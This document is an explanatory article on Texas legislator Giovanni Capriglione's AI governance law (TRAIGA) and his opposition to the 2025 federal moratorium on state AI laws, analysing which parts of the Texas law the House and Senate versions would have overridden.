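# Giovanni Capriglione's opposition to the proposed 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

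## Capriglione, the Texas AI law and the federal proposal

Giovanni Capriglione is a Republican member of the Texas House of Representatives. He wrote the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which Governor Greg Abbott signed on 22 June 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. While the bill awaited Abbott's signature, Congress was considering the moratorium, a provision in the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Capriglione opposed it publicly and raised his objections with the offices of both US senators from Texas. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the proposals were too vague and that Congress was still far from protecting his constituents itself. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on 1 July 2025.

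The dispute divided Texas Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz chaired the Senate committee that handled the moratorium, and that spring he had attacked the first draft of Capriglione's bill.

Capriglione represents District 98, in Tarrant County. He won the seat in 2012 by beating the incumbent in the Republican primary, and Ballotpedia's *Giovanni Capriglione* dates his service from 2013. Technology became his speciality. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), he chaired the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus and wrote both the state's Data Privacy and Security Act of 2023 and House Bill 150 of 2025, which set up the Texas Cyber Command. Treon, in *State Rep. Giovanni Capriglione Cancels Re-election Bid*, counts five technology bills from the 2025 session that Capriglione wrote or co-wrote and Abbott signed. Capriglione told the IAPP that states were moving on AI partly because they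 knew they had been slow on consumer privacy, and he wanted Texas to be early this time.

On 22 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote, Capriglione announced that he would not run again, reversing what he had said in June, and he did not file for the 2026 election. His term ends on 12 January 2027, so he will be out of office when the legislature next takes up AI in its 2027 session. Armin Mizani, whom he beat in the 2018 primary, won the Republican nomination for the seat, according to ATPE's *Armin Mizani*.

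### How the bill changed

The first version of TRAIGA grew out of work with Democrats. Capriglione belonged to an informal multistate group of lawmakers led by James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut. *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025), by the legislation-tracking firm MultiState, traces many of the draft's key features to Maroney's own bill. Capriglione wanted a conservative counterpart to such bills. In the autumn of 2024 he called it "a red state model, that other states can go and look at" (MultiState, *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor*, 2025). He filed the result, House Bill 1709, just before Christmas that year.

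HB 1709 borrowed heavily from Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Both regulate "high-risk" systems, which in the Texas bill meant those that are a substantial factor in consequential decisions about people, such as hiring. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. The bill's definition of that term, reproduced in LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB1709 Compare Versions*, covered any condition in which a deployed system creates unlawful discrimination, so intent was not required.

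The bill described in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025) would have required an annual impact assessment, another within 90 days of any substantial modification, and detailed records of training data. The record-keeping requirement appeared to go beyond the EU's AI Act. Consumers would have been told when they were dealing with AI and would have had a right to appeal harmful decisions. Small businesses were exempt.

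Some critics wanted a stricter bill. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who largely supported the bill, told Meyer that the words "substantial factor" left a loophole, since a company could escape the law by having a person rubber-stamp the system's recommendations. Most of the pressure came from critics who wanted the bill to require less. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, pointed out that developers modify frontier language models almost monthly, so companies would constantly be rewriting their compliance documents.

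Before the session opened, 24 signers from free-market and libertarian groups, including Americans for Tax Reform, Americans for Prosperity and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, wrote to Texas lawmakers opposing the draft. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI* reprints the letter. The signers called the draft a "restrictive, blue-state model" and recommended Utah's lighter law instead. They argued that the draft gave open-source projects too little protection and that compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, a complaint that the exemption in HB 1709 as filed partly addresses. They also noted that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had urged Congress to adopt a federal standard when his state's law passed. The argument for federal control was therefore circulating in Texas months before the moratorium appeared.

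Capriglione defended his bill in February 2025 and dropped it in March. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* attributes the change to criticism from business and free-market groups. The law firm Davis Polk says it followed President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which aimed to remove burdens on AI developers. Both put pressure on the bill, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

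The replacement, House Bill 149, kept the name but little of the structure. It dropped the high-risk category, impact assessments and general duty of care, and instead banned the use of AI for certain purposes. For private companies, the bans depended on intent. As filed, the bill also kept the consumer's right of appeal and added a ban on "political viewpoint discrimination" by AI systems, which Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* described as perhaps the most significant addition. Neither provision is in the final law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had signed the coalition's letter, welcomed the rewrite as "a sensible course correction". When the bill passed, he still called it excessive and thought the issues belonged at the federal level.

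On 7 April 2025, about three weeks after Capriglione filed the rewritten bill, HB 149, Cruz wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that had supported the multistate group, to ask about its federal grants. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, called the original TRAIGA "heavy-handed" and likened it to European regulation. It also said the bill required testing and approval before anyone could use an AI system, a step that Meyer's detailed account of HB 1709 does not mention. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025) letter names the Texas bill only in a footnote, by its old number. Cruz specified "original" and "as initially written", so his criticism cannot be read as a judgment of HB 149.

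The narrower bill passed the House 146–3 on 23 April and the Senate 31–0 on 23 May, and the House accepted the Senate's amendments 121–17 on 30 May, according to the certificates at the end of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to the IAPP that one goal of scaling back the bill may have been to placate federal lawmakers and avoid a complete moratorium. This was probably not the main reason, because Capriglione rewrote the bill in March and the Texas House passed it in April, while the moratorium did not reach a congressional committee until May. A general wish to avoid conflict with the federal government, given Trump's order, is more plausible.

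### What the enacted law does

The core of TRAIGA is a list of purposes for which people or government bodies may not use AI. The state of mind required for a violation differs from ban to ban.

| Banned purpose | Who must comply | Required intent |
|---|---|---|
| Inciting self-harm, harm to others or crime | Anyone who develops or deploys a system | The system "intentionally aims" at it |
| Social scoring that leads, or may lead, to unfair treatment or a breach of rights | Government bodies | Intent to assign a social score |
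| Identifying a person from biometric data, or from images gathered from public sources, without consent | Government bodies | Purpose of identifying a specific person; applies only where the gathering would infringe a legal right |
| Impairing rights under the US Constitution | Anyone who develops or deploys a system | "Sole intent" |
| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Anyone who develops or deploys a system, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate; disparate impact alone does not prove it |
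| Producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | Anyone who develops or distributes a system | "Sole intent" |
| Sexual text conversations in which the system poses as a child | Anyone who develops or distributes a system | Intentional development or distribution |

"Sole intent" is a demanding test. HB 1709 would have outlawed systems merely capable of producing sexual deepfakes. The enacted ban does not cover the maker of a general image generator, which has other purposes, even if some customers abuse the product. The discrimination rule also became narrower. An employer whose screening software rejects older applicants at a higher rate does not break TRAIGA unless someone meant it to discriminate, though other civil rights laws may still apply. Explaining the change to the IAPP, Capriglione said that Colorado regulates high-risk uses, while Texas tries to prevent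 and respond to harm from misuse.

Disclosure duties fall mainly on the state. An agency that offers an AI system to consumers must tell them, before or during the interaction, that they are dealing with AI, even when that would be obvious. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, and may be given through a link to a separate page. Health care providers that use AI in treatment must give patients the same notice by the date of first treatment, except in an emergency. Other private companies have no such duty. An agency need not carry out this or any other mandatory provision in a year for which the legislature has appropriated no money for it.

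TRAIGA amends an older Texas law that requires companies to get consent before capturing someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or face geometry for commercial purposes. A photograph on the internet no longer counts as consent by itself, unless the person in it made it public. But the act exempts the use of biometric data to train AI systems, as long as nobody uses the system to identify a specific individual. If a company later uses the training data for another commercial purpose, the older law's penalties apply.

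The regulatory sandbox lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without the licences they would normally need, and the state may extend a test for good cause. The Department of Information Resources runs the program, and participants report to it every quarter. The state cannot waive the bans in the table or the disclosure duties, even for participants. A new Texas Artificial Intelligence Council advises the legislature. The governor appoints three of its seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House appoint two each. HB 1709 would have given the council power to make rules, but the enacted text forbids it to issue anything binding.

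Only the state attorney general can sue under the act, but private citizens can complain through an online form, which the attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to set up. A complaint allows the attorney general to demand information about a system's purpose, training data, outputs and safeguards. Once a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended further action, a licensing agency can suspend or revoke the offender's licence or impose a penalty of up to $100,000.

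Before suing, the attorney general must give written notice and wait 60 days. A company that fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies faces no suit. Otherwise the penalties are:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that the court considers curable, or for breaking a written promise that the problem is fixed
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that it considers uncurable
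- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

The maximum penalties match those in HB 1709 but apply to a narrower range of conduct. The law also presumes that defendants used reasonable care, and they are not liable when another person misuses their system. Nor are they liable if they find a violation through their own testing, or through internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework such as that of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

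To show how liability could add up, Capriglione told the IAPP that an insurer whose AI tool wrongly refuses 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each refusal. The example fits the law's final text badly, because a mistaken refusal is not in itself a banned purpose and the discrimination ban does not cover insurance services where other statutes on unfair discrimination already apply.

### The moratorium

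The federal proposal appeared in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2025. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved it in a 26-hour markup, the meeting at which members amend and vote on a text. Its central sentence would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law or regulation on AI for ten years. The full House passed it later that month, by 215 votes to 214, as a small part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried much of President Trump's domestic program. Cruz had been planning a similar measure and, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025), had in mind the internet tax moratorium that President Clinton signed in 1998.

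Congress can displace state law in this way, which lawyers call preemption, because the US Constitution ranks federal law above state law. Congress often uses this power to replace many state rules with one national rule, but the moratorium would have blocked the state rules without supplying a national one. TRAIGA also contains a preemption clause, which overrides any city or county rule on the use of AI and replaces it with the state's own rules.

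Putting the moratorium in a budget bill was a tactical choice. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and a ban on state AI laws had little prospect of getting them. A reconciliation bill, a special kind of budget bill, needs only a simple majority. But it is subject to the Byrd rule, which lets senators strike out "extraneous" matter, roughly anything without a real effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on enforcing state laws looked vulnerable under that rule.

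Cruz therefore tied the provision to federal funding. According to Industry Insider's *Texas Gov. Signs Multiple AI Bills Despite Federal Moratorium*, his version would have barred states that regulate AI from receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), the federal fund for extending high-speed internet. Texas's allocation was $3.3 billion.

In a message attached to the signed copy of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Abbott wrote that he was signing TRAIGA because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". He added that if Congress did prohibit state enforcement, executive agencies were to do whatever was necessary to protect the state's federal funding.

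## Would the moratorium have overridden the Texas law?

The version that passed the House would probably have stopped Texas from enforcing nearly every AI-specific rule that TRAIGA places on private companies, but it would not have affected the sandbox or the advisory council. The Senate versions covered the same kinds of law but also tied the moratorium to broadband funding. By late June, their effect on Texas depended on what the state would lose by refusing to comply.

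### The House version

The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the text that the House passed on 22 May. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. The last term was broad, covering any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision.

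The main exception protected laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as licensing to make it easier to adopt. Such a law could not impose substantive requirements on AI, for example on design, data handling, documentation or civil liability, unless they were imposed under federal law or under a "generally applicable law" that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and non-AI systems. A separate exception let states enforce any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. According to the IAPP, the House added that exception and the words about interstate commerce shortly before the vote.

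The drafters joined the conditions of the main exception with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them. An ordinary civil rights statute would not qualify, because helping AI is not its main purpose. Supporters read the exception more broadly. R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* treats civil rights law, consumer protection and court-made common law as exempt throughout. That is probably what the drafters meant, but the law firm Goodwin, in *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), expected wide disagreement and probably litigation over the clause.

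### The Senate versions

Cruz published his first version on 5 June. The text in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) kept the ten-year ban almost word for word but placed it inside the BEAD statute. It added $500 million to the program, barred new BEAD commitments to states that broke the ban, and let the Commerce Department withdraw money it had already committed. It had no exception for criminal laws. This was still a ban. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out that the central clause applied to states whether or not they sought BEAD money.

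The 25 June revision came closer to a real funding condition. It renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it to states that received a commitment of BEAD money after the bill became law. A state could now, in principle, keep its AI laws by declining the money.

On 29 June Cruz agreed to a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic of the moratorium. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted several kinds of state law, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the right to control one's own name and likeness. But a law was exempt only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

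In *The AI Moratorium*, the legal researchers Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this condition would defeat the exemptions. Their example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers against imitation of their voices. The act's burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it would probably fail the test that Blackburn had negotiated to save it. R Street disagreed and predicted that states would get around the pause by writing AI rules as general laws. Arnold and Bullock's reading fits the wording better, because the burden test appears to apply to every item on the list. No court had to decide, because the deal collapsed within two days (Axios, 2025).

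### TRAIGA part by part

The table shows the likely result for each part of TRAIGA under the House ban, and under the Cruz–Blackburn text if Texas had accepted money that bound it to the pause.

| Part of TRAIGA | House ban | Cruz–Blackburn text |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on private developers and deployers | Probably unenforceable | Probably unenforceable; arguable for the child-protection bans |
| Notice to patients by health care providers | Probably unenforceable | Probably unenforceable |
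| Limits on government use of AI, and notices by agencies | Arguable | Arguable |
| Consent for commercial use of biometric data | Probably enforceable | Arguable |
| Exemption for training AI on biometric data | Survives | Survives |
| Sandbox | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Advisory council | Survives | Survives |
| Attorney general's investigations and penalties | Fall with the bans | Fall with the bans |

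The moratorium would have overridden TRAIGA's bans on private conduct because they apply only to AI systems. The exception for generally applicable laws would not have covered them, since TRAIGA has no matching rules for other software, and the exception for criminal penalties would not have applied because TRAIGA's penalties are civil. The discrimination ban covers only discrimination that is already unlawful, so the state could have argued that it adds no new requirement. But TRAIGA adds its own penalties and investigative powers, which apply only when someone uses AI. Under the moratorium, Texans would have lost this extra enforcement but kept the underlying civil rights laws.

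Sexual material involving children is a harder case. State Senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, warned in late June that Texas would be unable to enforce protections against AI-generated child pornography, according to GovTech's *Ted Cruz Moves to Stop Texas, Other States From Regulating AI*. She was writing about the Senate version, which had dropped the House's exception for criminal provisions. Under the House text, she would have been only partly right, because TRAIGA's civil ban would have gone but the Texas Penal Code offences it refers to would have stayed enforceable. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, argued that without the exception even a criminal statute on AI-generated abuse images could have become unenforceable, and gave a Utah law as an example. Cruz's side answered, in the Senate Commerce Committee's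 *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, that the program would not affect "tech-neutral" laws on such material. That description fits a criminal law that covers these images however they are made, but not TRAIGA's own ban.

The rules for government bodies raise a different problem, because the state is regulating itself. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, thought the moratorium would block laws about AI that a state buys, but apparently not laws about AI that it develops. On that reading, Texas could have enforced its notice requirement for a chatbot that an agency had built, but not for one bought from a vendor. The practical difference might have been small, since the moratorium did not stop agencies from giving the notice voluntarily. Alvarez also argued that federal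 control over a state's internal administration would conflict with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government.

That defence is weaker for health care providers, because most of them are outside government. Cantwell lists a Utah law that makes certain businesses disclose their use of generative AI among the laws the moratorium would override. TRAIGA's less visible provisions look much safer because they deal with agencies' paperwork. They tell state agencies to include AI in their technology inventories, and add AI use to the criteria for deciding whether an agency should continue to exist.

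Most of the biometric provisions, including TRAIGA's clarification that an online photograph is not consent by itself, belong to an older law that applies with or without AI. The exemption for AI training removes an obstacle to AI, and the House text protected laws that do so. However, Arnold and Bullock thought the Cruz–Blackburn burden test might endanger facial recognition and data protection laws, because those laws can affect AI systems disproportionately.

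The moratorium also threatened Capriglione's earlier work on privacy. Cantwell named Texas among the states whose privacy laws let consumers opt out of profiling and require companies to assess risky data processing. She expected the moratorium to block those provisions where they apply to AI but leave the rest of each law in force.

The sandbox fits the House exception closely because it lifts licensing rules. Only companies that volunteer for the sandbox have to file quarterly reports, though an opponent could call those reports a documentation requirement. The council cannot bind anyone, so it gives the state nothing to enforce.

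The attorney general's powers under TRAIGA depend on a violation of the act. With the bans suspended, complaints submitted through the form would rarely have led to enforcement under the act. The attorney general could still have used general consumer law, and Robert Brown, the Latham & Watkins lawyer, told the IAPP in 2025 that the office had "not been shy" about AI cases. TRAIGA had not yet taken effect, so those cases must have rested on other laws.

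Brown said of the moratorium that "there's really no version of this bill that could survive it." He was right about the bans. Capriglione had narrowed them a great deal in March, but the House text would still have blocked them because they singled out AI, however little they burdened companies. A bill with only the sandbox and the council could have survived, though it would hardly have regulated AI.

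### The insurer with 5,000 refusals

In Capriglione's example, an insurer's AI tool wrongly refuses 5,000 homeowners, and each refusal counts as a separate violation. At $80,000 to $200,000 each, the insurer would owe between $400 million and $1 billion.

The enrolled act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, does not support that figure. The $80,000 minimum applies only to violations a court considers uncurable. An insurer can reopen an application it wrongly refused, so a court might well consider such refusals curable, which would lower the range to between $50 million and $60 million. If the insurer fixed the problem and documented the fix within 60 days of the attorney general's notice, it would owe nothing. The number of violations is also uncertain, because the discrimination ban forbids developing or deploying a system with unlawful intent. A court could therefore count one deployment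 as one violation, however many people the system turned away, and add daily penalties if it continued.

These calculations also hold only if the insurer broke the law. TRAIGA does not ban mistaken refusals, and its discrimination ban exempts insurance services that other statutes already cover. The exemption also covers developers of AI systems that insurers use, so the attorney general could not use the ban against the software company. The likely penalty in Capriglione's example is therefore zero.

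A better example of how the act works would be a landlord who deployed a tool designed to reject applicants of one religion. If the tool rejected 5,000 people, the maximum penalty by Capriglione's way of counting would again be $1 billion. Under the House moratorium, Texas could have collected nothing under TRAIGA, but the housing discrimination laws that apply to landlords whether or not they use software would have remained in force.

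In the insurer's case, the moratorium would not have removed any protection that TRAIGA provided. Homeowners would still have depended on general insurance law, which also covers decisions by human underwriters and so fits the exception for generally applicable laws. Cantwell warned in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the broad definition of automated decision systems might block state oversight of insurance algorithms. That risk was greatest for insurance rules written specifically for algorithms.

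### The Senate's price for Texas

The House ban would have barred Texas from enforcing TRAIGA. The 25 June text would have let the state keep enforcing the law if it gave up some federal money, but senators disagreed about how much.

Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at stake. Texas had an allocation of up to $3.3 billion from the existing $42.45 billion BEAD fund, more than any other state. If the Commerce Department had divided the new money in the same proportions, Texas would have received about $39 million. Keeping TRAIGA would have cost the state roughly that much if Cruz was right, and could have cost it the whole $3.3 billion if Cantwell was.

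The federal government had committed the $42.45 billion in BEAD money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. The new text restricted money under "this section", which Cantwell took to mean the whole BEAD statute, and it mentioned those companies as well as the states. On her reading, a state would have to certify that it was not enforcing AI laws before it could pass on even its old allocation. She gave the example of Utah, whose $317 million would be frozen even though the state had asked for none of the new money.

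Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, reached the narrower conclusion that the bar on funding covered only new money, but they thought a separate clause let the Commerce Department withdraw any BEAD grant from a state that broke the pause. A state was most at risk if it accepted some of the $500 million and later broke the pause, even by accident. A state that refused the new money could still be at risk if the department withdrew its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and reissued the money with the pause attached. This reading better fits the wording that limited the pause to states receiving new commitments. Under it, accepting the new money would have been a poor bargain for Texas, which stood to gain about $39 million but would have put $3.3 billion at risk.

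The administration talked about the program as if it were mandatory. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs BEAD, said that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". The bill could do that only if every state complied.

The Senate published another draft on 27 June. The Center for American Progress thought it fixed nearly all the problems with existing BEAD money, though some doubt remained. Arnold and Bullock wrote two days later that the issues they had raised were still there. On 30 June, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) told senators that the text still did not settle whether states that accepted the new money could lose their original allotments.

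The condition might also have worked like a ban for a state that took the money. Bullock and Arnold thought private companies could probably sue to stop such a state from enforcing its AI laws, whatever the Commerce Department did. Abbott's signing message suggests that Texas would have complied if the larger sum was at risk, since he told agencies to protect federal funding. But only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA, and Texas elects its attorney general separately from the governor.

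### TRAIGA and the cities

TRAIGA's clause overriding local rules on the use of AI complicates any argument for states' rights, but it does not make opposition to the moratorium inconsistent. Under the US Constitution, states have powers of their own, while Texas cities get theirs from the state, so a legislator can defend the state against Congress and still overrule a city council. The clause is harder to reconcile with a general argument for local experiment or for leaving decisions to the government closest to the people.

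On the subjects it covers, TRAIGA gives cities statewide rules in place of their own, whereas the moratorium offered states nothing in return. But TRAIGA would also override city rules on some subjects it doesn't cover, such as rent-setting. Cantwell notes that San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have banned algorithms that set rents. TRAIGA would override a similar ordinance in Austin or Dallas if the software used AI. Those cities would then have no state rule on rent-setting and no power to enforce their own, much as the moratorium would have left Texas with no federal rule and no power to enforce a state one.

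## What Capriglione said, and the case on the other side

Most of Capriglione's known statements on preemption date from the four weeks that ended with the Senate vote. He opposed the moratorium throughout, mainly because it would block state laws while Congress offered nothing to replace them.

### His statements in 2025

On 3 June Capriglione spoke at the USA Artificial Intelligence Summit in Washington, on a panel with Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat in the Virginia House of Delegates, and Kirk Cullimore, a Republican state senator from Utah. In *Congress faces opposition from US state lawmakers to moratorium on AI laws*, Whitford (2025) reports that Capriglione said the moratorium could block Texas laws on deepfakes and on AI in health care and autonomous vehicles. He called it "just too big of a hammer to wield." He said Congress was "not at the same time coming up with a solution"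 and so risked leaving "hundreds of millions of Americans with no protections" from people who use AI to do harm. Whitford adds that Maldonado's concern about the Tenth Amendment resonated with both Republicans, but quotes neither of them on it.

The deepfake example was only partly right when he gave it. The House text, the only version public at the time, exempted laws with criminal penalties. According to Industry Insider, the Texas bills that Abbott signed later that month included a new criminal offence for making sexually explicit deepfakes. The example became much stronger two days after the panel, when Cruz's first version dropped the exemption for criminal penalties.

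Capriglione spoke to the IAPP after Abbott signed TRAIGA on 22 June, while the moratorium was still before the Senate. He called the federal proposals both too vague and too "proscriptive", meaning they forbade too much. He said the unclear wording could, for example, prevent municipalities from approving data centres. He expected "thousands of court cases" whatever the final language.

The data-centre example is weak. The House text would have stopped governments from enforcing restrictions on AI, but not from granting permits, and its main exception protected laws that made permits easier to get. Capriglione may have meant that city officials unsure of their powers would delay decisions. A later federal proposal, the White House framework of March 2026, would have left states in charge of zoning for AI infrastructure, according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmakers Respond to Trump's Proposed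 National AI Framework*.

On 1 July, hours after the Senate removed the moratorium, Capriglione posted on X that the vote was "a huge win for responsible AI" and that America would lead the AI race "the right way". GovTech's *Senate Drops AI Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* quotes the post. In an interview the same day for Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*, he said everybody now realized "how close to impossible it would be to create a federal AI model". He expected the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, to be as active on AI as he had been on privacy.

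In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too onerous. That month Capriglione called for "partnership, not preemption", which leaves room for some federal role. In June he had told the IAPP that he was "happy to work with anybody" on AI policy.

### His contacts with the Texas senators

In the 1 July interview, Capriglione also said he had told Senator John Cornyn and Cruz's staff directly that he opposed the moratorium. Privacy Daily's article does not date these contacts or include a response from either office.

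Cornyn's public position is at least consistent with it. He had "been concerned" about the provision because its effect on the new Texas law was uncertain, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Capriglione, who wrote that law, might well have raised the same point. Cornyn was also reluctant to have any federal regulation of AI because he was unsure that Congress could keep up with the technology, a doubt much like Capriglione's. But other Texans were also objecting to the moratorium, so Cornyn could have formed these views without hearing from Capriglione.

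Cruz's position did not visibly change. He defended the moratorium until his deal with Blackburn collapsed, then told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily" and blamed "outside interests" for its failure. Capriglione's public opposition is well documented and consistent, but there is no evidence that his private contacts changed either senator's mind.

### Did he say that the moratorium would override TRAIGA?

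No available report quotes Capriglione as saying so. On 3 June he listed subjects that Texas law covers but did not mention TRAIGA. He may have had it partly in mind, since it covers some sexual deepfakes and requires health care providers to tell patients about AI, but Abbott had not yet signed it. When the IAPP raised the moratorium, he said that most of the work on TRAIGA, including its filing, came before Congress proposed the ban. On 1 July he was confident that the attorney general would enforce the law, which implies that the threat had passed, but he did not say how serious he thought it had been.

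Others made the point directly:

- In May, The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) warned that the moratorium could freeze HB 149 before it took effect.
- Treon, in *Federal Budget Bill Threatens Texas AI Regulation Framework*, wrote that it would make TRAIGA impossible to enforce.
- The lawyers behind Ropes & Gray's *Navigating TRAIGA* (2025) were more cautious and said that it "could override TRAIGA".
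- State Senator Angela Paxton wrote to Cruz and Cornyn that it would leave the state's work "rendered moot", a letter quoted by The Dallas Express.

Capriglione usually spoke of TRAIGA as an achievement. When it passed on 30 May, he called it the nation's "most robust, outcomes-based AI regulatory framework", in a statement that Pluribus News quotes. My guess is that he may have seen little advantage in telling the governor, who had not yet signed the bill, that Congress might soon make it unenforceable.

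### Would Congress write its own rules?

Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, shared Capriglione's main objection. He told Privacy Daily in May that the case for preemption would be better if Congress had already passed bipartisan AI legislation.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended the moratorium as a pause that would give Congress time to write a national framework. When he addressed the 3 June summit by video, before Capriglione's panel, he did not mention the moratorium but praised the recommendations of a bipartisan House task force on AI, which he hoped would become "a to-do list for future Congresses".

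The weakness in Obernolte's argument is that the moratorium didn't require Congress to work through that list. It would have lasted ten years even if Congress passed nothing. The pause might also have made a federal law less likely, because companies free of state rules would have had less reason to ask for one. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the proposal a ten-year "free pass", according to the IAPP.

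But Capriglione exaggerated when he said that Americans would have "no protections". General consumer and civil rights laws would have remained in force. Congress also showed that it could act on at least some AI harms. In May 2025 Trump signed a law that Cruz had steered through Congress. It criminalizes sharing intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them.

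Obernolte did eventually produce a framework. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to keep the government informed about their most advanced models and plan for serious risks, according to Novak (2026) in *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, but states could still have applied general laws and regulated models already in use, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. TRAIGA covers both development and deployment, so Texas would probably have lost only part of it.

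The draft was much narrower than the moratorium, and supporters outside Congress had also narrowed their request. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked for temporary preemption of "certain" laws while Congress developed a lasting framework. But if the 2025 moratorium had passed, state laws would have been suspended for eleven months before this draft appeared, and Congress had still not enacted the draft by early December 2026. So far, events support Capriglione's doubts about Congress more than Obernolte's confidence.

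Capriglione has made no known statement on the 2026 proposals. StateScoop's article on a letter from state legislators opposing the draft does not mention him, nor does the organiser's announcement, Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). In March 2026, Angela Paxton spoke for Texas in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). She liked the idea of strong federal legislation but wanted states to keep their powers until it existed. Capriglione's remark that a federal model was "close to impossible" suggests that he expected less from Congress than she did.

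### Lawsuits

Capriglione gave no basis for his figure of "thousands of court cases", but he had good reason to expect disputes. Cullimore predicted at the June panel that judges would disagree about how the moratorium applied to particular laws, even within a single state.

It was unclear whether the moratorium would cover state privacy laws. Steve Elkins, a Democrat who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told the IAPP that the moratorium would probably preempt its rules on profiling, although those rules never mention AI. Companies profile consumers with methods ranging from simple regression to neural networks, and he thought that "no judge or jury" could determine where AI begins. Collin Walke, a lawyer who had led work on a privacy bill in the Oklahoma House, did not expect the moratorium to cover such laws at all. Since two specialists disagreed about this, companies and attorneys general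 would surely have disagreed about it in court.

Supporters answered that fifty sets of state rules also cause lawsuits. On 9 June the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than 100 other business groups sent Senate leaders a letter supporting the moratorium. The letter cited a Chamber report in which most small businesses worried that other states' laws would raise their compliance and litigation costs. Adam Thierer of R Street predicted that opponents would challenge TRAIGA itself in court.

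This reply is somewhat persuasive over ten years, because appeals courts could have gradually settled what the moratorium covered, whereas new state laws keep raising new questions. But TRAIGA is a poor example of a law that encourages lawsuits, because only the attorney general can sue under it.

### The patchwork argument

Capriglione told the IAPP that Congress was a long way from having anything that would "sufficiently protect my constituents". Supporters of the moratorium replied that AI is a national industry and that a patchwork of state rules would hold it back. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Privacy Daily in May that Congress was responsible for interstate commerce and that a "hodgepodge" of state rules would be a "bad outcome".

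Cruz said that the 1998 internet tax moratorium, his model for the AI moratorium, had kept state laws from fragmenting online commerce. The comparison is loose, because the 1998 law barred certain taxes, initially for three years, and did not stop states from protecting online shoppers.

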